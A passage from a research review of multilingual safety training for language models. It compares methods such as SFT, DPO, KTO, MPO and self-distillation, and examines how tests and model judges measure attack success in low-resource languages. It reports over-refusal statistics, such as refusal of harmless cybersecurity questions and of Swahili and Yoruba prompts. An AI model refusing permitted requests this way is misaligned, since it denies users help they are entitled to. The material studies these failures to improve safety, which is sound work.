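| Spanish | 0.8 | 2.1 (Portuguese) | 0.4 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 1.9 (Spanish) | 0.4 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 3.9 (Czech) | 2.0 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 4.6 (Slovak) | 2.4 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 6.1 (Czech) | 3.6 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 18.0 (Latvian) | 3.4 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 13.8 (Lithuanian) | 6.2 |

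Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, but their results only partly support this. Safety transferred well between Spanish and Portuguese and fairly well among the Slavic languages, but transfer between Lithuanian and Latvian, which are also related, was the weakest. French data worked better for Czech (1.9%) than Slovak data did, and English data worked better than data from the close relative in every comparison.

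The model's existing knowledge of the training language seems to matter more than how closely that language is related to the test language. Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of English and French, so the model may learn a general rule from safety training in those languages, while in Latvian it may learn little more than to avoid particular phrases. The results also partly reflect the model switching languages. After training on French, it answered only 13% of Czech prompts in Czech, compared with 65% after training on Slovak.

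In seven of the 11 other languages, English data even gave a lower attack success rate than data in the language itself. So for a small model, data from a related language isn't a good substitute for English data. The main benefit of related-language data may be that the model more often answers in the right language.

### Adding English to Hindi data

Developers sometimes leave out English because they want a model for one language. Paul and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training their 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on translated Hindi examples, with and without the original 200,000 English ones. The table gives Hindi results after SFT, with the Hindi-only version first in each pair.

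| Hindi examples | Open questions (1–5) | Maths (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.02 / 4.12 | 29.49 / 38.67 | 36.56 / 45.44 |
| 40,000 | 4.17 / 4.29 | 34.72 / 40.79 | 41.24 / 45.92 |
| 60,000 | 4.21 / 4.29 | 36.09 / 42.15 | 44.09 / 45.44 |
| 80,000 | 4.35 / 4.23 | 35.71 / 40.26 | 45.44 / 45.28 |
| 100,000 | 4.16 / 4.15 | 38.97 / 40.86 | 45.12 / 46.39 |

Adding English data helped most when Hindi data was scarce. With 20,000 Hindi examples, it raised maths and instruction-following scores by about nine points each. With 100,000, the gains were 1.9 and 1.3 points, and answers to open questions no longer improved. The mixed sets have 200,000 more examples, so part of the gain may come from training on more data rather than from English. A developer with little Hindi data benefits either way, because English examples are free to add.

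The results support keeping English general data in the mix, but like Paul and colleagues' other tests, these don't measure safety.

### How many languages a guard model needs

Guard models return a label, so they can't answer in the wrong language as an assistant can. This makes it easier to measure what each added language contributes. *CultureGuard*, from NVIDIA, trained guard models on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each model in 17 languages. The table gives average F1 scores on the paper's own test and on PolyGuardPrompts.

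| Training languages | CultureGuard, prompts | CultureGuard, responses | PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | PolyGuardPrompts, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (English, Hindi) | 79.13 | 80.40 | 70.71 | 68.10 |
| 4 (plus Arabic, Japanese) | 84.30 | 84.20 | 78.59 | 73.33 |
| 6 (plus Spanish, Chinese) | 84.79 | 83.89 | 78.66 | 71.56 |
| 9 (plus German, French, Thai) | 84.95 | 85.25 | 79.00 | 73.12 |
| 12 (plus Italian, Korean, Dutch) | 85.34 | 84.68 | 79.04 | 73.16 |

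Going from two languages to four raised scores by 3.8 to 7.9 points. Adding eight more languages raised them by at most about one point, and one score fell slightly.

The averages include languages the model had trained on, but gains in those languages alone can't explain the first jump. Arabic and Japanese would each have had to gain 44 points to raise the first column's average over 17 languages by 5.2, so the model must have improved in languages it hadn't trained on. The extra languages also brought extra data, so the gain may not be due only to variety.

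All the test languages have far more text available than Khmer or Yoruba. The results suggest that a developer who wants to cover Danish or Czech needs to train on only a handful of varied languages. They don't show that four languages would be enough to cover Yoruba, which the underlying model may have very little ability in.

### Methods that need less data in the target language

Good responses are hard to obtain in low-resource languages, so several groups have developed training methods that need fewer of them. The table compares four of these methods with SFT and DPO.

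| Method | What it needs in the target language |
|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts, each with a good response |
| DPO | Prompts, each with a better and a worse response |
| Unpaired preference training (KTO) | Prompts, each with at least one response marked good or bad |
| Reward-gap optimisation (MPO) | Pairs, as for DPO, but 100 per language gave good results |
| Multilingual consistency loss | Translated prompts (the responses can be in English) |
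| Self-distillation | Translated prompts without any stored responses |

### Unpaired preferences for Singlish

Preference pairs are awkward for harmless prompts, because someone has to produce a worse response to a question that the model already answers well. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) avoids this by learning from single responses marked good or bad. With r(y) as in DPO, its loss is

good response: λ₁ [ 1 − σ( β ( r(y) − z ) ) ]

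bad response: λ₂ [ 1 − σ( β ( z − r(y) ) ) ]

The reference point z measures how far the model has moved overall from its starting point, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the good and bad examples. The loss falls when a good response gains more probability than z or a bad one gains less.

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared KTO with SFT and DPO in Singlish, using SEA-Lion, a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 8B. They built 25,000 examples from Singaporean forum posts, half of them harmful. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and SEA-Lion's answers served as the bad responses to harmful prompts and the good responses to harmless ones. They tested each model on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts.

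| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts (%) | Refusals of harmful prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO without harmless prompts | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

KTO caused almost no over-refusal, much less than DPO, but the last row suggests that the harmless prompts in its training data made the difference. Without them, KTO caused slightly more over-refusal than DPO, which was trained only on harmful prompts. DPO can also learn from harmless prompts, but unlike KTO it needs someone to supply a refusal as the worse response, as Neuwinger and colleagues did for MSafeTemp.

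SFT alone got nearly all of the safety benefit with an over-refusal rate of only 1.2%. If a team has good refusals and plenty of harmless examples, adding a preference stage may not be worth the effort.

Lim and colleagues report that their best model reduced toxicity by 99%, a figure that Lemofouet and colleagues repeat. In the table, toxicity falls from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%, while 99.6% is the refusal rate. A toxicity rate of 8.7% is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 99.6% unless the toxicity classifier flagged many refusals. That is plausible, because GPT-4o had a list of offensive Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals, and the model may have learned to repeat them when refusing. The model may therefore be safer than its toxicity rate suggests.

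### Matching the reward gap in English

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a model's behaviour in English as the target for other languages. They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe response a to an unsafe response b with the reward gap

G = (1/|a|) log π(a|x) − (1/|b|) log π(b|x)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the responses in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers. They calculated the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 English pairs and their Google translations.

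| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 9 | 15 | 22 | 50 | 57 | 55 |

A gap of 1.58 means that the safe response is, on average, about 4.9 times as likely per token as the unsafe one. In Bengali, the ratio is only 1.04, so the model has almost no preference. Clumsy translations may partly explain the low Bengali ratio, because they make both responses unlikely.

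Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) trains the model to widen the gap in the target language until it matches the English one:

loss = ( β G_target − G_English )² + ‖ h − h₀ ‖²

G_English comes from the frozen original model, and β scales the target gap. In the second term, h is the model's internal vector for the English prompt and h₀ is its value before training, so this term keeps the model's handling of English from changing much. Unlike DPO, which keeps rewarding a wider gap, MPO stops doing so once the gap reaches its target.

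Zhao and colleagues trained on the 100 pairs in English and six other languages, 700 pairs in all. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail. These rates count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so they are higher than under the usual definition.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six languages | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
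| DPO | 14.7 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

The Swahili results are the most impressive, because SFT and DPO made hardly any difference there. The improvement was smaller for Gemma-2-9B, whose average fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. General ability hardly changed in either model.

MPO doesn't protect against label flips. If the translator turns "frighten" into "persuade", the English pair still sets a wide gap as the target, and the model learns to refuse the harmless Swahili request. With only 100 pairs, though, a native speaker could check every one in a few hours.

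### Aligning the model's internal vectors

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term called the multilingual consistency loss to an existing English training procedure. The loss compares the internal vectors that a model computes for the same prompt in different languages, and rewards the model for making them collinear, meaning that they lie along the same line. If the Swahili and English versions of a request have nearly the same vector, what the model learns about refusing the English one should also apply to the Swahili one.

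The method that Bu and colleagues tested targets the weakness that Oppong and colleagues measured in African languages, where most of the English refusal signal disappeared after translation. It needs translated prompts, but the responses can stay in English. Bu and colleagues report that it improved safety with several model architectures and training methods and had little effect on general ability.

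The method relies even more on accurate prompts than SFT does. A mistranslated prompt would teach the model to treat "persuade" in Swahili like "frighten" in English, which could affect its other responses as well as its refusals. The method also assumes that a request means the same thing everywhere, so it can't teach the model about harms that exist only in the target language.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

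*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (May 2026) needs no stored responses in any language. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the prompt in, say, Bengali. As the teacher, it also sees the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The teacher usually refuses harmful requests because the English version triggers its existing safety training. The procedure for each prompt is as follows:

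1. Either the student or the teacher writes a response.
2. At each token of the response, both roles give a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

The loss is the average, over all positions t in the response, of

wₜ × Σᵥ sₜ(v) log [ sₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ]

where sₜ(v) and qₜ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. The weight wₜ is large when the teacher is confident and the student gives a low probability to the teacher's favourite token. This tends to happen at the words that decide whether an answer is a refusal.

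The training prompts came from XSafety and were only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The next table gives attack success rates on MultiJail in ten languages for Llama-3-8B, again counting invalid answers as failures. The last column gives accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test.

| Training | MultiJail, average (%) | Swahili (%) | Bengali (%) | Knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 69.5 | 14.0 | 48.2 |
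| SFT | 8.5 | 50.8 | 1.6 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 8.4 | 53.3 | 1.6 | 41.5 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation, teacher writes | 2.9 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 46.6 |
| Self-distillation, student writes | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 48.2 |

Self-distillation nearly eliminated the failures in Swahili without any Swahili training data, and the version in which the student writes the responses kept the model's general knowledge intact. The teacher needed both the English prompt and the instruction to reason in English. The average attack success rate was 7.0% with only the prompt and 8.0% with only the instruction. Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead resulted in a higher rate, 11.6%, and reduced the knowledge score to 18.6%.

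MPO clearly beat DPO on average in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. In this paper's comparison, MPO did worse than DPO on average and left the model less safe in Bengali than before training, although it still did much better than DPO in Swahili. The two papers used different versions of Llama and different training data. Since each paper's own method did best in its tests, a developer should try at least two of the methods on their own model before relying on either published ranking.

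Zhang and colleagues also trained on XSafety prompts and tested on MultiJail, but their student models learned from o1-mini's responses and mostly became less safe. A model that learns from itself has an easier task because it already has the teacher's style and abilities. It also learns from the teacher's probabilities at every token, which contain more information than a finished response.

The financial saving is small. The paper estimates that generating the responses would have cost $650 for SFT and $1,200 for DPO. More importantly, the developer doesn't need a second model that writes good Javanese, or people to correct its output. The translated prompts still have to be accurate. The general tests of knowledge and maths also wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions about email accounts.

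Self-distillation also can't supply language skills that the model lacks. Qwen3-8B failed on 94.9% of Swahili prompts before training and on 63.8% afterwards. After training, 57.1% of its answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. The model had learned to reason safely in English about the Swahili requests, but it often couldn't write a usable refusal in Swahili.

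## Testing whether the training worked

After self-distillation, Qwen3-8B gave few unsafe answers to harmful Swahili prompts, but most of its answers were unusable. A sound test has to distinguish a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests from one that has seen the test prompts before, refuses everything or can't write the language. The most detailed results come from Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained four small models on MSafeTemp, their template-based dataset, and tested them in 60 languages.

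### Keeping the test separate from the training data

Splitting a dataset at random doesn't work when many of its prompts come from the same seed. Each WildGuardMix seed in MSafeTemp has roughly 600 harmful versions in different languages and wordings. If a developer set aside a random fifth of these versions for testing, each test prompt would have about 480 other versions of the same seed in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues instead split the seeds, putting all versions of 2,000 seeds into training and all versions of the other 500 into the test.

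The training and test sets can still share local terms, because each language has one cultural card and localised prompts in both sets draw on its short list of names. In languages it had trained on, Apertus-8B's rate of harmful answers to localised HarmBench prompts fell from 10.5% to 0.1%. The rate also fell from 13.7% to 0.1% in languages whose cards were not in the training data, so familiar names can't explain much of the improvement.

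A test also provides less evidence than its number of prompts suggests. The HarmBench part has about 170,000 translated harmful prompts, but they are versions of only 200 requests, and a model that answers one version is more likely to answer others. If the prompts were treated as independent, a measured rate of 10.3% would have a margin of error of about 0.14 points. Neuwinger and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty by resampling the requests, keeping all versions of each together. For Apertus-8B before training, this gave a 95% interval of 8.6% to 12.3%.

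### When nonsense passes for safety

A judge that only checks for harm will label an unintelligible or off-topic answer as safe. Suppose a user asks in Yoruba for a message to frighten a roommate, and the model replies with a few repeated words about houses. The reply contains no threat, so it lowers the attack success rate as much as a refusal would. The same reply to a harmless prompt doesn't count as over-refusal because it isn't a refusal, so a model that answers everything with nonsense gets 0% on both measures.

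Something close to this happened with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues found that 3.5% of its answers to MultiJail prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe, compared with 4.3% for the version Meta released with safety training. The base model looks slightly safer, but more than half of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

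Excluding unusable answers avoids this mistake but can leave very few answers to score. After training on MSafeTemp, Olmo-3-7B's attack success rate in Amharic appears to have risen from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. HarmBench has nearly 3,000 translated harmful prompts per language, but in at least one language fewer than 30 of the trained Olmo's answers could be scored. That language may well be Amharic, since 3 harmful answers out of 13, or 6 out of 26, would give 23.1%. If so, the training had no measurable effect on Olmo's safety in Amharic, because the model gave hardly any usable answers.

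It is better to report the share of all answers in each of four categories (harmful, refusal, relevant and safe, and unusable), and to do this for harmless prompts too. A native speaker can check a sample of the supposedly safe answers in an hour or two. The test should also score language consistency, which was poor in the smaller RefusEU model, and general ability. Ability is best tested in the target language, because an English maths test can't detect a severe decline in a model's Amharic.

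### What the MSafeTemp models gained and lost

Neuwinger and colleagues started from released models that already had some safety training. They applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then DPO, with one training run per model. The table gives results before this training, after SFT and after DPO, in that order. The safety columns show average percentages over the non-English HarmBench prompts. General knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K) are standard tests in English, and higher scores are better.

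| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 67.1 / 60.6 / 62.3 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 61.6 / 60.1 / 61.7 | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 70.2 / 63.1 / 64.0 | 80.2 / 72.8 / 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 72.0 / 65.2 / 63.6 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |

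Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Llama became much safer with almost no increase in over-refusal, but its maths score fell by 15.5 points. Olmo now gives about 19 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts, but refuses about 17 more of every 100 harmless requests.

Testing Olmo only in English would have missed almost all of the drop in attack success and the rise in over-refusal, because they occurred in the other languages. In English, its attack success rate was already low and fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, while over-refusal stayed at about 10%.

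The over-refusal rates are probably too high, since human raters doubted many of the "harmless" labels. Wrong labels affect the change in each model's rate less than the rate itself, because the model answered the same prompts before and after training. They still distort the change if the model learned to refuse prompts that really were harmful.

The loss in maths may have little to do with the safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instruction data, which made up most of the SFT mix, and their other runs partly support this. When they trained the base version of Apertus-v1.5 on the safety data alone, its maths score hardly changed, from 67.6 to 66.8. With the general instructions added, it fell to 58.0. But the base version of the older Apertus-8B lost about five points either way. A developer with better general examples could probably avoid some of the loss, but would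 still need a maths test to check.

Neuwinger and colleagues don't report language consistency, so it isn't known whether the trained models refuse Swahili prompts in Swahili.

### Languages left out of training

MSafeTemp has training data in 44 languages, and the HarmBench test adds 16 more. If a model improves only in the 44, it has probably learned phrases in each language rather than a general rule. The improvement carried over well to the other 16. The table gives the average attack success rate before and after the full training, excluding English.

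| Model | 43 training languages (%) | 16 other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 / 1.1 | 11.0 / 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 / 2.8 | 15.1 / 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 / 2.0 | 16.0 / 2.1 |

Several of the 16 languages are easy cases because the training data includes languages very close to them, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian, and Portuguese for Galician. But the success rate of attacks on Apertus also fell below 2% in Basque, Georgian and Armenian, which have no close relatives among the training languages.

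The African languages look different. The next table gives rates before and after training for the five in the test.

| Language | In training? | Apertus-8B, attack success | Apertus-8B, over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 4.3 | 15.3 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 / 1.4 | 7.1 / 10.5 | 16.8 / 2.6 | 5.8 / 5.6 |
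| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 27.3 | 20.4 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 14.7 |
| Hausa | No | 11.1 / 6.9 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 8.7 / 3.6 | 10.4 / 7.7 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 / 9.7 | 3.3 / 0.0 | 26.9 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Apertus became very safe in the three African languages it trained on, but improved much less in Hausa and Zulu. These two account for about three-quarters of its gap between training languages and others. Its average for the other 14 is 1.4%. This is some of the best evidence that training data in a language is worth having when that language is both low-resource and unlike the rest of the training set. The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose rate in Hausa ended up the same as in Amharic.

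The averages also hide large increases in over-refusal in some languages. Apertus refuses fewer harmless prompts overall than before, but in Yoruba its over-refusal rate rose from zero to more than a quarter. Both models' over-refusal averages include at least one language with fewer than 30 scorable answers, and Yoruba could be among them, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Olmo's over-refusal rate in Swahili rose even more, from 0.3% to 45.1%, while its attack success rate there fell from 20.3% to 1.0%. A developer who plans to release a model in Tanzania should look at the Swahili results before the average over 60 languages.

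### What the experiment leaves open

The training and test prompts have different seeds, but the same model wrote both with the same instructions, so a trained model may partly have learned to recognise this style. The results are consistent with this. Before training, Apertus-8B was about equally vulnerable to HarmBench prompts (10.3%) and held-out WildGuardMix prompts (10.5%). After training, the rates fell to 1.4% and 0.5%, a larger improvement on the test whose seeds come from the same source as the training data.

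Tests from other sources sometimes give different results from MSafeTemp's own. One of them, OR-Bench, consists of English prompts that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while its rate on the MSafeTemp counterparts rose by less than a percentage point. Neuwinger and colleagues had a judge examine OR-Bench and found that around 20% of its prompts are harmful. Some of Llama's new refusals may therefore be correct, but the refusal rate alone can't show how many.

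The models trained on safety data without general instructions are a clearer case. After SFT, this version of Apertus-v1.5 refused 10.9% of the MSafeTemp counterparts, and the version with general instructions refused 15.6%. Leaving out the general data lowered refusals on this test but raised them from 5.2% to 66.6% on a set of harmless cybersecurity questions in English. The template test missed this fault, which would have been obvious to any programmer who used the model. DPO later reduced both cybersecurity figures to below 5%.

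The paper says that templates improve alignment, but its experiments mostly compare each model before and after the training. None of the four models has a control version trained only on English data or on ordinary translations of the same seeds. The gains could therefore come from the templates, the number of languages, or the large amount of safety data.

The nearest thing to a comparison uses published models from two earlier projects, both based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuwinger and colleagues tested them on MultiJail in nine languages besides English:

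| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsafe answers, average (%) | Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| MPO | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| MSafeTemp | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| RefusEU | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RefusEU did best, even in three languages far from the European ones in its data. But it trains on refusals alone, and the comparison includes no over-refusal rate for it, so the model may refuse nearly everything. MPO's result is also surprising, because Zhao and colleagues reported a fall from 31.9% to 6.0% on MultiJail. They counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, while this test counts only unsafe ones, and the judges differed too. Perhaps MPO mainly turned irrelevant answers into proper refusals, a useful change that this test wouldn't detect.

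### How far model judges can mislead

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers check some of GPT-4's verdicts on their Aya models. The speakers read prompts and answers in six languages and said whether each was harmful.

| Training | Harmful according to GPT-4 (%) | Harmful according to native speakers (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 | 81.8 |
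| DPO alone | 22.3 | 38.3 | 75.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 79.7 |

GPT-4 and the speakers ranked the four models in the same order, so GPT-4 was good enough to show which training worked best. But it greatly overestimated how safe the models were and slightly overestimated the improvement. SFT followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 53% according to GPT-4 and 46% according to the speakers.

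Aakanksha and colleagues call the agreement high, but at the rates in the last row, chance alone would give 64% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.44. If all the figures in that row describe the same answers, the speakers marked about 30 out of every 100 answers as harmful, and GPT-4 flagged 12 of those, plus two that the speakers considered safe.

A developer can use a sample like this to correct a judge's figures. Let s be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the judge reports a harmful rate of m, the estimated true rate is

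h = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here s is about 0.40 and f about 0.03, so a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 19%. A reported rate of 2% is lower than the false alarms alone should produce, so the formula gives a negative number. At that level, the judge's errors are larger than the differences between models, so ranking a model at 1.7% above one at 2.0% makes no sense. Both s and f can vary by language and model, so each language needs its own sample, including both answers the judge passed and answers it flagged.

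Nobody has done this for the MSafeTemp models. The native speakers in that project rated prompts but never saw the models' answers. Neuwinger and colleagues had two Llama-based judges rescore 5,000 answers that Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave before and after training. Both judges' scores also showed less harm after training, with reductions of 6.5 to 17 points, but labels for individual answers often differed. Of 1,134 answers that the main judge had labelled harmful, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 611 safe. The main judge is stricter and counts partial help as harmful, so it may overstate harm, unlike GPT-4 in the Aya study.

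The main judge and Llama Guard 4 agreed less on answers in low-resource languages (kappa 0.31) than on answers in English (0.53). Adding more judges of the same kind won't show which judge is right about an answer in Yoruba.

The judges agreed much better about refusals of harmless prompts, with a kappa of 0.90. But when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared. Many of the answers previously counted as refusals were partial or heavily qualified, which is annoying for a user but better than no answer.

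### Prompts written in the language

Tests translated by a language model can make a model look better than it is. Du and colleagues compared human and model translations of a reading test. The models they tested scored 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the model translations, so using model translations removed most of the gap between English and the other languages.

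Du and colleagues' safety results show how misleading this can be. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili and by only 5 in Tamil, although Tamil was slightly worse than Swahili over all tasks. They attribute the difference to the translations, since people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones. For an assistant, the effect could go either way, because a prompt that is easier to understand is easier both to refuse and to answer harmfully.

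One alternative is to collect prompts from native sources. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines text from forums and social media with translated and localised English prompts. The test has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Bengali and Malay, which the paper classes as low-resource by their share of Common Crawl. Each entry has one of four severity levels. The lowest is for harmless prompts that sound risky, so the test can also measure over-refusal.

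For the translated part, a model or Google's translation service produced a first version, a model scored and revised it, and people corrected the result. In samples from the two low-resource languages, translation by a model alone left errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes what a prompt asks for, but a developer who tests a Bengali model on uncorrected translations will be using many prompts that contain errors.

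The native part has its own weakness. Ning and colleagues used two guard models to select the harmful texts, so the test is unlikely to include insults that neither model detected, which are the ones a native-language test should be best at finding.

Native prompts also make it hard to compare languages. On *LinguaSafe*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a vulnerability score of 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian (lower is safer). The model may have been much less safe in Hungarian, or the Hungarian prompts may have been harder. Translated sets are useful for measuring gaps between languages. Native prompts are still well suited to finding out whether the training worked, because the developer compares one model on the same prompts before and after training.

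Neuwinger and colleagues included two tests of this kind. On the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aya Red-teaming, all four models improved, but their scores were already between 0.5 and 2.1 before training, so there was little left to gain. The other test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, uses naturally occurring text in 17 languages and measures how toxic a model's output is. Here the results were mixed:

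| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 4.7 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 7.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |

Apertus-8B and Llama became slightly more toxic after training, although both became far safer on HarmBench. The two results can move in opposite directions because avoiding toxic language is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. They also show that the large gains on template prompts don't extend to everything a user might write.

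Most low-resource languages still lack suitable tests. UbuntuGuard covers African languages and SEA-SafeguardBench covers Southeast Asian ones, but both are for guard models, and UbuntuGuard's wording is machine-translated. AfriGuard's reviewed test prompts are a better starting point for testing an assistant. But a model first wrote them in English, so a developer would do well to add some that speakers wrote themselves. Even 100 per language would give the reviewers material independent of the training data and its generator.

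## Limits set by the model being trained

Even accurate, varied safety data written by native speakers can do little to improve a model's safety in a language it handles poorly. In 2024, Shen and colleagues concluded that models' limited ability in low-resource languages was the main reason safety training worked so poorly there. Newer experiments are more encouraging, but their results conflict on what goes wrong inside the model.

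### The 2024 experiment

Shen and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. They used NLLB to translate HH-RLHF, an English dataset of preference pairs. They balanced the resulting training set between five languages they class as high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five they class as low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

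They first used SFT. They then trained a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, on the translated pairs, and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write higher-scoring responses. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. All figures in the table are percentages. The harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant answers, high-resource | Relevant answers, low-resource |
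|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| SFT, then reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. Even that smaller drop is partly an effect of how the rate is calculated. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 20 of every 100 answers in the low-resource languages were harmful both before and after SFT. The rate fell because refusals rose from about 5 to 8 per 100 answers.

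Adding the reward model undid much of the improvement. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, so in those languages the assistant was learning from practically random feedback.

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. A gap appeared only during safety training, even though the training data was balanced. Shen and colleagues therefore traced the problem to pre-training, the first stage, in which the model had seen very little text in Igbo or Kamba. To test this, they repeated SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. The rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, so the extra pre-training may have helped slightly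 in both groups, but the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

Poor translation could also explain the results. If NLLB blurred the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer in Igbo, even a model with excellent Igbo couldn't have learned much from the pair. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise to their scores, but their experiment can't separate the effect of a weak model from the effect of bad data.

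The 2024 finding doesn't hold for every model. Neuwinger and colleagues later found that training on MSafeTemp made Llama-3.1-8B much safer in several low-resource languages. Their models were newer than Llama 2 and already had some safety training, so the safety data had more to build on. A narrower version of the 2024 conclusion still holds. Safety data can teach a model when to refuse, but it contains far too little text to teach the language. Qwen3-8B still wrote mostly unusable Swahili after self-distillation had made it much safer.

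### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to interpret it, or may have detected the harm without refusing. To try to distinguish these cases, Aziz and colleagues compared the model's average internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, which gave them a "harmfulness direction". They scored each prompt by its position along this direction.

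The scores also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model usually refuses.

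Aziz and colleagues then tried to correct this without retraining. They built a small classifier from the high-resource data and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. As the model ran, they raised or lowered its harmfulness signal to match the classifier's output. The table gives average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages before and after this correction.

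| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 / 62.7 | 13.5 / 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 / 90.8 | 10.1 / 11.3 |
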